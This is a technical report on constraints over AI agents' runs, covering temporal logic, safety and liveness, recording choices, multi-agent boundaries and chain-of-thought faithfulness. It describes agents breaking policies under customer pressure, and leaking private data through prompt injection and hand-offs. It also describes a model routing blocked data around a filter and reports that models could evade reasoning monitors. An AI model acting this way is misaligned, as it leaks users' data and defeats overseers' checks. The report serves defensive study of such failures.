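# Architecture-neutral constraints on agent trajectories

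## What is a constraint on trajectories?

A constraint on trajectories is a rule that permits or forbids whole runs of an agent based on what the agent does, without mentioning how it arrives at its actions. One example is "Send no message after reading a private file." A rule such as "Keep the weights in the third layer below 0.5" doesn't qualify, because only a neural network has layers and weights. Researchers on concurrent programs (programs in which several processes run at once) developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to state what a program must do without restating the program. Computer security researchers later adopted it, and people who build assistants out of large language models have now taken it up again. Those assistants read mail, open files and move money through software tools, and nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what it will do next.

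A rule that ignores an agent's internal workings might constrain any agent, whether it is a hand-written script, a trained network, a system that reasons with probabilities, or some mixture. It is not obvious whether one set of constraints can do this, and stating the question requires a few definitions.

### Agents, environments and runs

In this report, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions over time. This is a broad category. Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, in the section *Agents and Environments*, lists a person, a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation as examples. The environment is everything outside the agent that supplies its observations and responds to its actions. For an office assistant, that means the user, the files, the mail server and anyone who writes to the user. An agent's architecture is how it produces its actions: written rules, a trained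 network, probabilistic inference, or a mixture of these.

Textbooks distinguish what an agent does from how it does it. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, describes an imaginary table that lists the action the agent takes for every possible sequence of observations. The table would usually be infinite, but it completely describes the agent's external behavior. A program produces the table's entries, and many different programs can produce the same table.

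Poole and Mackworth describe a household agent that buys toilet paper. It orders four dozen rolls when fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is under 90% of its 20-day average, one dozen when the stock falls below a dozen, and otherwise nothing. The agent can store the last twenty prices or, more simply, a single running estimate of the average. The estimate gives more weight to recent prices, so the two versions will sometimes order on different days. The rule "never order more than 48 rolls at once" applies to both, and anyone with the order records can check it without knowing which version is running.

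A trajectory is the time-ordered record of one run, also called a trace or execution in computer science. The choice of what to record matters, but for now a list of events such as "reads a private file" and "sends a message" is enough. An agent usually has many possible trajectories, because users ask for different things and some agents choose partly at random. An agent's trajectory set contains all the trajectories it can produce in a given environment.

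A constraint can also be treated as a set, containing the trajectories it permits. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property of programs as a set of sequences of states, and a program has the property when every sequence it can generate belongs to the set. Similarly, if T is the agent's trajectory set and C is the constraint, the agent satisfies the constraint when T ⊆ C. An agent that has completed a thousand runs without a violation still fails to satisfy C if a single forbidden trajectory remains possible.

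### The message rule

The running example comes from computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers how a computer can run code from strangers without letting it leak information. One policy bars the code from sending messages once it has read a file. Narrowed to private files, the rule is that the agent sends no message after it has read one.

The rule is the set of all trajectories in which no "send" comes after a "read". The run "check calendar, send, read, summarise" is in the set because the agent sent the message before opening the private file. The run "read, check calendar, send" is outside it. The rule allows both reading and sending, so checking each action separately can't distinguish the two runs without also checking the order.

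The third way of writing the rule uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences that Amir Pnueli proposed for checking programs in 1977:

G(read → G ¬send)

Here "read" and "send" are atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at each step of the run. The sign ¬ means "not". The arrow means "if … then", and an if-then statement counts as true wherever its first half is false, so steps without any reading satisfy it automatically. G, for "globally", means "at this step and at every later one". The outer G applies the statement in brackets to every step of the run, and the inner G bans sending from the moment of reading to the end. Without the inner G, the formula would only forbid reading and sending in the same step.

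The other three basic operators are F, X and U. F, for "finally", means "at this step or some later one". X means "at the next step". The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q happens at some point and p holds at every step before it.

Schneider drew the rule as a small machine with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the former and moves to the latter when a read occurs. From "file read" there is no arrow for a send, so the machine rejects any run in which one turns up. (It differs from the formula in one corner. If a single step could be both a read and a send, Schneider's machine would let that step through and the formula would not. With one event per step the two agree.)

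The rule has become more relevant with language-model assistants. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal a user's data when an assistant has access to private data, is exposed to text the attacker controls, and can communicate with the outside world. A hostile instruction in an incoming email may be enough. The message rule prevents this combination by blocking outside communication as soon as the assistant has read private data.

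### Four office assistants

Suppose an office can choose between four assistants. All four can check the calendar, read files (some of them private), send messages and answer the user's requests.

One is a hand-written script with a flag that starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the script reads a private file. The script checks the flag before any send and does not send if the flag is 1. Schneider gives essentially this program as a second version of his two-state machine, with one conditional instruction for each arrow in the drawing.

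Another is a trained neural network that reads everything so far and outputs the next tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "send this text to that address", which ordinary software then carries out. Its training may have taught it the message rule, and its user may have included the rule in its instructions, but no line in the network states the rule. Instructions make a model more likely to follow a rule but don't guarantee that it will. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested language models as customer-service agents under policies such as "authenticate the user before opening an order". With no safeguard beyond their instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. In one test, the policy required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude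 Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to a PayPal account that an insistent customer had named.

The third assistant is a probabilistic planner. It assigns probabilities to things it cannot see directly, such as which folder contains the figure the user wants, and updates them with every observation. It estimates how well each available action would turn out and picks a good one, breaking near-ties at random. Such a planner may almost always rate sending after a private read as a poor choice, but the rule allows no exceptions.

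The last example is a hybrid, in which a language model proposes actions and a rule filter passes or blocks each one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes one such system, ContrAgent, which compiles temporal-logic formulas into small automata and checks every proposed tool call before the tool runs. If a call breaks a rule, the model receives a short explanation and can try something else. Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C intervenes earlier when the model's weights are public, checking a tool call while the model is still generating it. Its conformance in the tests above was 100% for both models. The agent in these cases is the model and the filter together, so the model alone would be a different agent with a different trajectory set.

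Poole and Mackworth point out that an agent can act only on the part of its history that it has retained. So any of the four assistants that both reads and sends must retain at least one bit to keep to the message rule: whether it has read a private file yet. The script stores this bit in its flag, and the hybrid stores it in its filter. The planner may store it among its recorded facts. The network may store it too, spread over many numbers, but finding it there is a research problem.

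### Safety and liveness

The message rule requires that something never happen, while other constraints require that something eventually happen. Computer scientists call the first kind safety properties and the second kind liveness properties, because the two behave very differently.

A safety constraint is one whose every violation occurs within a finite part of the trajectory and cannot be undone later. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, if a trajectory σ violates the constraint, then σ has some finite beginning α such that every continuation of α also violates it. The message rule is a safety constraint because once the agent has read a private file and then sent a message, nothing it does next can undo the violation.

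A liveness constraint requires that something eventually happen, and no finite beginning of a run can violate it. Formally, every finite beginning α has at least one continuation that satisfies the constraint. The standard example is G(request → F answer), which requires the agent to eventually answer every request. An agent that has ignored a request for ten thousand steps has not violated this constraint, because it could still answer at the next step.

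These definitions treat runs as infinite, but real runs end. The usual fix is to treat the last state of a finished run as repeating forever or, if the run is a list of events, to add endless steps in which nothing happens. A request that is open when the assistant shuts down then stays open forever, so the run violates the constraint. ContrAgent treats sessions similarly, counting an unmet obligation as pending during the session and as a failure once the session ends.

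A liveness constraint requires that something eventually happen, but sets no deadline. *Liveness* (Lamport, 2024) explains why such a constraint is useful even without one. Adding a deadline, even one of a billion years, turns it into a safety constraint, since an observer who has watched for a billion years knows whether the agent missed it. But deadlines require detailed accounting of time, and the version without a deadline is often easier to establish. If that version fails, so does every version with a deadline, because a program that never finishes will not finish by any deadline. Lamport also notes that a program can satisfy a ban on two processes entering a protected section together by never letting any process in. Similarly, an assistant that nobody has switched on obeys the message rule perfectly. For the assistant to be useful, the rule must be paired with a constraint such as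 "the agent eventually answers every request."

Many constraints are neither purely safety constraints nor purely liveness constraints. One example is "the agent works until someone tells it to stop, and someone eventually does", written "work U stop" in temporal logic. It combines the safety constraint that the agent does not stop working before someone tells it to with the liveness constraint that someone eventually tells it to. An agent that stops too early violates the safety part at an identifiable moment. If the agent works forever because nobody tells it to stop, the liveness part is violated, but there is no particular moment at which the violation occurs.

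Alpern and Schneider proved that every constraint is the intersection of a safety constraint and a liveness constraint, so a trajectory satisfies the original exactly when it satisfies both parts. Their proof uses topology, but the argument can be given in words. Let P be any constraint. The safety part, S, contains every trajectory whose finite beginnings can all be continued into a member of P. The liveness part, L, contains every trajectory except those that are in S but not in P. Any trajectory in both S and L must be in P, because L excludes the members of S that are not.

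We still need to show that L is a liveness constraint. Suppose some finite beginning α had no continuation in L. Then every continuation of α would lie in S but outside P. But a trajectory is in S only if each of its beginnings, including α, has a continuation in P. This is a contradiction, so L is a liveness constraint.

For the working agent, S consists of the runs in which it works until someone tells it to stop, plus the run in which it works forever and nobody tells it to stop. L contains every run except that last one. This L is weaker than "someone eventually tells it to stop", but intersecting either with S gives the original constraint, so the split is not unique.

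The same paper shows that every constraint is also the intersection of two *liveness* constraints, as long as there are at least two possible states, so one should not conclude from the theorem that safety and liveness are the fundamental parts of a constraint. For instance, the message rule is the intersection of "obey the rule, or else end up idle forever" and "obey the rule, or else end up sending forever". Both are liveness constraints because any beginning can be continued so as to satisfy either one, and a run that satisfies both must obey the rule because no run can end both ways. The division into safety and liveness is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. For a safety constraint, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, which for the script would be "if the agent has read a private file, the flag is 1". For a liveness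 constraint, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of requests ahead of this one in the queue.

The working agent controls whether it stops early, but whether anyone tells it to stop depends on the environment. Xiao and colleagues build this distinction into their rules, which they call contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee from the agent, and the agent is at fault only if the guarantee fails while the assumption holds. The message rule needs no such assumption because the agent does both the reading and the sending.

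### Why anyone wants a single set

An office that adopts the message rule will probably keep it longer than any one assistant. It may start with the script, move to a language model, and later replace that model with a better one. It may also run several assistants side by side, some of them bought from vendors who do not disclose how they work. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents such opacity as a selling point of the protocol, which lets agents from different makers cooperate without revealing their internal memory, proprietary logic or tool implementations. The harm, private data leaving the office, is the same whichever assistant is used. Working out again for each new assistant what counts as preventing that harm would be tedious and rather risky.

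There is some evidence that rules about behaviour keep working better than instructions do when the agent changes. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which written procedures permit some goals and forbid others, and measured how often the agent correctly held back on the forbidden ones. With one Gemini model, it did so 94% of the time when the procedures were written into the prompt and 98% of the time with the external checker. With a smaller model of the same family and the same rules, the prompt's figure fell to 45% while the checker's stayed at 98%. Two of the three authors work for the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of, so independent replication would be useful. The direction of the result is still expected, because the checker's verdict depends on the proposed action and the run so far, not on which model proposed the action.

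### Three separate questions

"Can one set of constraints serve every agent?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The formula G(read → G ¬send) is the same for every agent, but its meaning depends on labelling, the step that decides which raw events count as "read" and which as "send". For the script, a read is a request to the operating system to open a file. The neural network might get the same private text without opening anything, because a user pasted it into the conversation or because it came up in a search result. For the hybrid, labelling must also settle whether a send has occurred when the language model asks to send a message and the filter refuses. ContrAgent deletes the refused call from its record, so no send has occurred by that record, but a log of the model's raw output would include one for the same run. Xiao and colleagues claim that their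 rules carry over unchanged between agents *that share a tool interface*. That qualification matters because agents with different interfaces may need different labelling.

Can anyone check the constraint for every agent? Checking a single finished run is easy, provided the record contains what the rule mentions: one feeds the run to Schneider's two-state machine, and the agent's architecture does not come into it. Records often fall short, however. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, took recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using assistants, and checked them against rules such as "no irreversible action without prior approval". The recordings contained no approvals at all. The rules therefore fired on every action of a risky type, and flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks along with 29.3% of the harmless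 runs. Nothing was wrong with the logic; a list of suspicious keywords would have done as well. And checking a run is not the same as checking an agent, whose whole trajectory set has to lie inside the constraint. With the script one can read the code and prove it. With the network one can watch runs, or try to prove something about a very large mathematical function, or put a monitor in its path to block violations. (Schneider also proved a limit on which constraints a monitor of that last kind can enforce.)

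A constraint can fail to capture what people care about even when the other two questions have good answers. Schneider warned that his rule, which forbids sending after reading, matches the informal requirement only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep inside the system, and likewise for "read". The rule can also be too strict. It stops an assistant from reading a confidential contract and emailing the client a summary, even when the user asks for this. And it can be too lax, since data can leave by routes that nobody thought to label. When Xiao and colleagues looked at the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent had missed, they found that 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only diverted the agent from its task, while in others the agent's ordinary reply gave the attacker what he wanted. If "send" means only the use of the email tool, an assistant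 can read a private file, repeat its contents in a reply to the wrong person, and still satisfy G(read → G ¬send).

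## What counts as a trajectory?

A single run can obey the message rule in one record and break it in another. No record holds everything that happened, so whoever sets one up has to choose which variables to write down, where the agent ends and its environment begins, how long a time step lasts, and when recording stops. Control theorists found a general way to state these choices long before language-model agents existed, and it helps show which choices can change whether a run obeys a rule.

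### Systems as sets of trajectories

Engineers often picture a system as a box that turns inputs into outputs. Willems (2000), in *Modelling dynamical systems using manifest and latent variables*, started from the trajectories instead. He defined a dynamical system as a triple:

Σ = (T, W, B)

T is the time axis, the set of moments the trajectory covers. (It is not the trajectory set T of the previous section.) W is the signal space, which contains every value the recorded variables can take at one moment. A trajectory is a function from T to W, and Wᵀ is the set of all such functions, including those the system cannot produce. B, the behaviour, is the subset of Wᵀ that the system's laws allow.

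For a planet, T is the real line, W is three-dimensional space, and B contains the paths that satisfy Kepler's laws, such as the law that each path is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. These laws rule out all other paths without giving a mechanism, and Willems regarded every model as "an exclusion law" of this sort.

A constraint on an agent has the same form. For an office assistant, T might be 0, 1, 2 and so on, and W might contain the events "check calendar", "read", "send", "answer" and "nothing". The assistant's possible trajectories are then one subset of Wᵀ, and the trajectories the message rule allows are another. Checking whether the first subset lies inside the second requires the same T and W for both, so someone has to choose them first.

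Willems also chose not to sort the variables into inputs and outputs at the start. Zerz (2008) explains in *Behavioral Systems Theory* that the sorting follows from the system's laws, which often allow more than one. This suits agents fairly well, because a single step can be hard to classify. Reading a file is partly an action, since the assistant requests the file, and partly an observation, since it receives text. The message rule works without classifying the step as one or the other.

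Models usually contain more variables than anyone cares about. Willems called the ones a model is about *manifest* and the auxiliary ones that enter during modelling *latent*. In a model of an electrical circuit, the voltages at the outer wires may be manifest and the voltages at the internal joints latent. The laws first give a full behaviour, B_full, whose members are pairs of a manifest trajectory w and a latent trajectory ℓ. The manifest behaviour is what remains when one asks only whether a suitable ℓ exists:

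B = {w : there is an ℓ such that (w, ℓ) is in B_full}

The state of Schneider's two-state machine is a latent variable in this sense. It can be treated as a flag with three laws: it starts at 0, it is 1 at every step after a read, and a send can occur only while it is 0. A sequence of events obeys the message rule exactly when flag values can be assigned to its steps so that all three laws hold. The flag is part of how Schneider writes the rule, and we can't infer anything from it about the agent's internals.

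Willems's elimination theorem shows that latent variables can always be eliminated in this way when the laws are linear differential equations with constant coefficients. The manifest behaviour is then described by equations of the same type in the manifest variables alone. This is not always possible in temporal logic. For example, the rule "check the calendar at every even-numbered step and do anything at the odd ones" is easy to write with an auxiliary bit that flips at each step, but no formula in G, F, X and U expresses it without the bit. The bit helps state the rule but doesn't change which trajectories it permits.

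### One run, four records

Schneider wrote that the manner of representing executions was "irrelevant here". They could be sequences of atomic actions, larger steps, program states or state-action pairs. This was correct for his purpose, because his theorem about what a monitor can enforce requires only that runs are sequences with beginnings. But he noted that the machines that check particular policies read symbols that depend on the policy and on how executions are represented. He also warned that the vocabulary of operating systems is coarse, so policies must often approximate what people want.

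The effect shows up as soon as one applies the message rule to a real run. Suppose a user asks the language-model assistant to confirm Thursday's meeting with a client. The assistant looks up the calendar. The calendar program opens the meeting's attachments to prepare previews, including a private contract, but none of the contract's text reaches the assistant. The assistant emails the client to confirm the time. The user then wants the firm's outside accountant to have a salary figure, so the assistant opens the private salary file and passes the figure to a second assistant that handles correspondence. The second assistant emails the figure to the accountant, and the first tells the user that the job is done.

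Here are four records of that run, in which answering the user does not count as sending.

| Record | Contents | Message rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls of the first assistant | calendar, send, read, hand off, answer | Obeyed |
| Operating-system events | open calendar, open contract, send, open salary file, pass data, send | Broken at the email to the client |
| Tool calls of both assistants | calendar, send, read, hand off, send, answer | Broken at the email to the accountant |
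| Tool calls of both assistants, closed at the hand-off | calendar, send, read, hand off | Obeyed |

The operating-system record causes a false alarm at the first email, since nothing private had reached the assistant by then. The office could tell its monitor to ignore files that the calendar program opens by itself. But a different calendar program might return the preview text to the assistant along with the meeting time, and the monitor would then need to record the background read.

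A record can also omit events that a rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues describe a recorded run with four tool calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. Their conversion drops the search and the read, because read-only calls produce no event. The remaining two events are enough to check their rule, which requires approval before any irreversible action. But every agent would pass the message rule on this stream, however much it leaked, because the stream never contains a "read" event.

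A record is sufficient for a rule if any two runs that leave the same record either both break the rule or both comply with it. The stream just described is insufficient for the message rule, because a run that reads and then sends leaves the same record as a run that only sends.

One can reduce a detailed record to a sparser one but can't go back, so a rule written for a sparse record can be applied to a detailed one after reducing it. Xiao and colleagues define a fixed function that turns the complete history of events into a list of agent actions, and they check their rules on that list. An office with an operating-system log could likewise reduce the log to the reads and sends the two assistants asked for, if the log shows which those were, and then apply the rule. The verdict would then match the one from the tool calls of both assistants. The violation at the email to the accountant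 would remain, but the false alarm at the email to the client would disappear, since it arose only from applying the word "read" directly to the raw events.

### Where the agent ends

The hand-off is not a contrived case. *AgentFlow* (2026), which is about analysing the code of agent programs, opens with a small program of the same shape. A research agent can search the web and can pass the task on to an operations agent, which has the email tool, and the two share a session memory. Neither the hand-off nor the shared memory appears in the code as an ordinary function call, so conventional analysis may miss the route between them. (The program does require approval for every email.)

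If the research agent also has access to private files, each agent satisfies the message rule in every possible run, yet the two together can send out all of those files. The research agent's record can never contain a send, because it has no email tool, and the operations agent's record can never contain a read.

In Willems's treatment of connected systems, each component has terminals where it connects to other things. When two components join, the variables at the joined terminals become internal to the whole, and the remaining terminals connect it to the outside world. If we draw the boundary around the first assistant alone, its hand-off to the second crosses that boundary. Drawing it around both assistants makes the hand-off latent, or internal, and the email to the accountant manifest, or externally visible. A rule against private data leaving the office should therefore apply at the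 office's terminals.

Rules for single agents may still be practical, for instance when the two assistants come from different vendors. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a research manifesto, allows for rules on an individual agent, a group or an entire process, and suggests that parts of a global rule might become local ones. For the message rule, the second assistant could treat any hand-off from an assistant that has read a private file as a private read of its own. This stops the leak, but every hand-off must carry a mark showing whether such a read has taken place. After a hand-off that counts as a private read, the second assistant can no longer email anyone, even if the note it received was "the office closes at five".

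Longer chains make the marks harder to maintain. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, lists what can go wrong as a task passes through sub-agents and outside services: context gets compressed, permissions get misread, and the system as a whole departs from its instructions even though each action looked permissible locally. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often these problems occur.

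### Time steps and endings

Xiao and colleagues give each agent action one position in the trajectory. They record a tool's result in the entry for the original call, not as a new step, so "next" in their formulas means "at the agent's next action". In *AgentLTL* (2026), a trace is likewise a numbered list of tool calls. Numbered positions are enough for a rule such as "ask for confirmation at the step before a deletion", but not for "within ten minutes", because they give the order of actions and not the time between them. Kekatos and colleagues wanted time-based rules, such as one that accepts a user's consent only if it is less than 24 hours old, but found that the recorded runs in the benchmarks they studied had no timestamps.

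The message rule is fairly robust to the choice of step. Its formula doesn't use X, so inserting idle steps or recording one event over two steps makes no difference. But merging steps can lose the order of events. If each step covers a day, the record might show only that the assistant read a private file and sent a message on Tuesday, not which it did first. The formula and Schneider's machine give different results for a step that is both a read and a send, so the verdict would depend on which one we used. The same problem can arise with one step per reply, since some language models issue several tool calls in one reply.

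Extending a record can change the verdict on a safety constraint only from obeyed to broken, as in the fourth row of the table, where recording stopped just before the email to the accountant. For a liveness constraint, the verdict can also change from broken to obeyed, because an answer may come after the shorter record ended.

Someone or something has to decide when a trajectory is complete. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), which deals with duties that agents leave undone, treats the trajectory as complete when execution ends. In *MENTOR* (2026), the agent ends the run itself with a special "done" call. Its duties are due before that call, and a shield between the agent and its tools blocks the call while the task is incomplete. But such a shield can't stop a run from ending because the money has run out, which can happen in Akhbari's *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent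 Automated Research Systems* (2026), where every run has a fixed budget. Systems that run continuously may have no natural end. *Behaviora* (2026), a proposed architecture for describing the behaviour of robots and agents, lists the boundaries of an episode among its open questions.

The main difficulty with the message rule is memory that outlasts a session, so it makes sense for the rule's record to cover the same period as the assistant's memory. Akhbari distinguishes shared state that disappears at the end of a run from state that carries over to the next one. Suppose the assistant reads the salary file on Monday, saves a note to its lasting memory, and emails the accountant on Tuesday. If each session has its own record, both sessions obey the rule, and the violation shows up only in a record that covers both days. If the office instead wipes the assistant's memory every night, applying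 the rule to a record that runs for years would permanently bar the assistant from sending anything once it had read a private file.

### Is obedience in the eye of the beholder?

If a verdict depends on boundaries and variables that people choose, there may seem to be no fact about whether an agent obeyed. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about agency itself. On a common account, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that each of these four conditions depends on a choice by the observer.

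The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on the activity, and the boundary of a learning system might include a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer's model includes. Goals are too easy to attribute. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, and dismissing this as meaningless requires some further principle. A fixed table that lists an action for each input responds to its inputs but never changes, so whether it counts as adaptive depends on the definition. Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that a thermostat has agency relative to some frames but not others. They acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical and that they have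 not yet rigorously defined a frame or given a formal proof.

Whether a system obeys a constraint also depends on the choice of boundary and variables, as the four records above show, but unlike agency, it doesn't depend on the choices about goals and adaptation. The message rule applies to the hand-written script, and would apply to a broken thermostat with an email connection, without anyone having to decide whether either has a goal or adapts. Two people can disagree about whether a system is an agent and still agree that it sent a message after reading a private file.

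Second, Abel and colleagues describe the choices behind agency as arbitrary and leave open how to pick a good frame, but the harm a constraint is meant to prevent narrows the choice a great deal. The office wants private data to stay inside, so the boundary should include every assistant that can pass data to another, "read" should cover every way private text can reach any of them, each step should contain one event, and the record should last as long as the assistants' memory does. A lawyer who needs to know which of two vendors is at fault would draw a boundary around each assistant separately and might find that neither broke the rule. Her verdict doesn't contradict the office's, because she asked about a different system, and each verdict is a fact about the run within its own frame.

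### How much of the inside to record

Papers on AI agents from 2026 differ widely on how much of an agent's internal processing belongs in a trajectory. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), which builds on Michael Jackson's work in requirements engineering, is at one end of this range. It focuses on the phenomena that a machine and the world share and leaves out the language model's internal logic. AgentLTL's list of tool names, arguments and results fits this focus. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), the model generates text that may include reasoning, a fixed parser extracts the command, and only the command counts as the action.

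*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, stores the model's reasoning text in the recorded action, together with the tool call. Two models that issue identical calls for different stated reasons then have different trajectories, so a constraint could permit one and forbid the other. Akhbari goes further and records the acting agent's private memory. He defines an agent by its memory, which must persist from turn to turn, and classes a one-off model call as a module. Ferreira counts internal state updates, waiting and deliberate restraint as behaviour, and starts an episode when an intention becomes active.

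Akhbari and Ferreira use the extra variables to draw distinctions. Akhbari wants to find out whether a research system improved because of its memory or because of something else, such as the way its agents communicate, and this requires a record of the memory. Ferreira wants to distinguish an assistant that considered interrupting its user and decided against it from one that had no reason to consider it. Both assistants stay silent, so they look the same from outside. His history includes an internal test, at each step, of whether any commitment is ready for action, and the two cases differ in those tests. He concedes that an outside observer can tell them apart only where the system exposes the tests.

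Each of these variables limits a constraint to agents that have the variable, which is a problem if the constraint is supposed to bind every kind of agent. For example, the office might adopt the rule "send no message while private memory contains text from a private file", but in practice this would be a different rule for each agent. For the network, private memory might be the text currently available to it as input. The script's memory holds a single bit and no text, so the script could attach the salary file to an email straight from the disk and still obey. The planner's memory consists of probabilities, so somebody would have to decide how confident about a salary the planner must be before its memory "contains" the figure. Rules about beliefs and intentions run into this problem everywhere.

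*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes language-model agents as having a changing memory and a hidden reasoning step before each action, and contrasts them with "stateless reinforcement learning agents". This overstates the contrast, since many reinforcement-learning agents have memory, but a constraint on memory or hidden reasoning would exclude those that don't. Ferreira describes his vocabulary as agnostic about the computational substrate. It may be neutral about hardware and algorithms, but it isn't neutral about organisation. To count as an agent, a system must have perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a way of appraising what matters, so the script with its one flag probably wouldn't qualify.

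A constraint can refer to an internal variable and stay architecture-neutral if the variable is observable. In control theory, a variable is observable if one can deduce it from the recorded variables and the system's laws. The flag in the message rule is observable because anyone with the list of reads can work out its value at every step, whether or not the agent stores a flag. The counters in Xiao and colleagues' checkers, which track things like the number of calls to a tool, are observable for the same reason, but an agent's private memory usually isn't.

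A rule about private memory constrains nothing once the memory is eliminated the way Willems eliminates latent variables. A run then counts as acceptable if *some* content of the memory would make it acceptable, and an empty memory would make any send acceptable. Eliminating the flag still left a constraint because a law tied the flag to the reads.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text is hard to classify. It appears in a log just as a tool call does, but people mostly want it recorded because it might reveal something about the model's internal computation.

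OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra counts chains of thought as part of the "full trajectories" that the company monitors in its internal work. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra's written reasoning is a weaker guide to misbehaviour. Under adversarial conditions, models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in the company's other tests. Still, a developer has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness in its own product, and OpenAI concludes that auditing needs techniques that look beyond the chain of thought.

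Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written text, and unfaithful when some of that influence bypasses the text. The text must contain enough information to reach the answer, and the model must also depend on it, because a model could write such text as a rationalisation and still answer directly from the prompt.

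A common test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. It also reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. However, work from 2026 found that models often keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. An office therefore can't measure its assistant's faithfulness once and rely on the number afterwards.

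Better tests need more than a record of the run. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors in the prompt that the chain of thought named as decisive, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. This requires running the model again. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks the model's internal states from layer to layer as it generates text, on the hypothesis that faithful and unfaithful reasoning take different paths. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

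Another view, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* attributes to work from 2025, is that a chain of thought is best considered an "externalized computational state", more like the scratch paper of someone doing long division than a report to a reader. On this view it is a form of private memory, with the drawback described above. The script and the planner write no reasoning, and future neural networks may not either. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before they write a word. The experts mainly feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

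A rule about written reasoning would also give odd results for the agents it does fit. Under the rule "the assistant's reasoning never proposes sending private data", an assistant would break the rule by raising the idea and rejecting it, but could leak the salary file without comment and still obey. The office can still log the chain of thought and read it when something goes wrong, since a log may hold more than any constraint mentions. The message rule applies to this text only when it leaves the office. If the assistant quotes the salary file in its reasoning and the office stores its logs with an outside company, the rule should count that as sending private data.

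## Which constraints are independent of how an agent is built?

Once an office has settled what to record and where the agent ends, it can ask whether its rules survive a change of assistant. For a constraint C like the message rule, the answer follows from the definition of satisfaction, T ⊆ C. Take two agents in the same environment, with trajectory sets T₁ and T₂ recorded in the same way:

If T₁ = T₂, then T₁ ⊆ C exactly when T₂ ⊆ C.

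If T₂ ⊆ T₁ and T₁ ⊆ C, then T₂ ⊆ C.

So agents with the same behaviour satisfy the same constraints, and removing some of an agent's behaviour never makes it violate a constraint it satisfied before. The argument doesn't depend on flags, weights or probabilities, so it applies to the script, the network, the planner and the hybrid.

The two lines describe different strengths of independence. Ordinary constraints have both, but secrecy may not. Two agents with the same possible trajectories always keep a secret equally well, but removing some of an agent's possible trajectories can make it leak a secret it used to keep.

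### Replacing one agent with another

"Less behaviour" means fewer possible runs, not fewer actions within a run. Suppose the office's current assistant answers every request, sometimes after checking the calendar and sometimes straight away. A replacement that always checks the calendar first has fewer possible runs and still answers every request. An assistant that ignores all requests also does less in the everyday sense, but the run "request, nothing, nothing, …" was never possible for the original, so T₂ is not a subset of T₁. This is why narrowing preserves liveness constraints as well as safety constraints. (An agent with no runs at all would satisfy every constraint, so the theory requires trajectory sets to be non-empty.)

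Programmers use the second line when they develop a program by stepwise refinement, which *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes. They start from a specification and replace it with successively more concrete versions until a computer can run the result. Each version permits only behaviour that the previous version permitted, so the finished program satisfies every constraint that the original specification guaranteed. The versions may use different vocabularies. If the specification describes a queue and the program uses an array, for example, a function translates the program's trajectories into the specification's terms before anyone compares them. An office makes the same kind of translation when it labels the opening of a salary spreadsheet as "read".

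Adding a filter to a language model can add trajectories as well as remove them, because the model sees the refusal and responds to it. Suppose a model always emails clients what they ask for, so it never has a reason to use the shared folder that clients can open. The office adds a filter to enforce its message rule. The filter refuses an email containing a salary figure and returns an explanation, and the model saves the figure in the shared folder instead. This trajectory was impossible for the model alone. If the office also has a rule against putting private text in shared folders, the model satisfied that rule before the filter was added but no longer does. The office would therefore need to check its other rules again after adding the filter.

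### Secrecy takes more than one run

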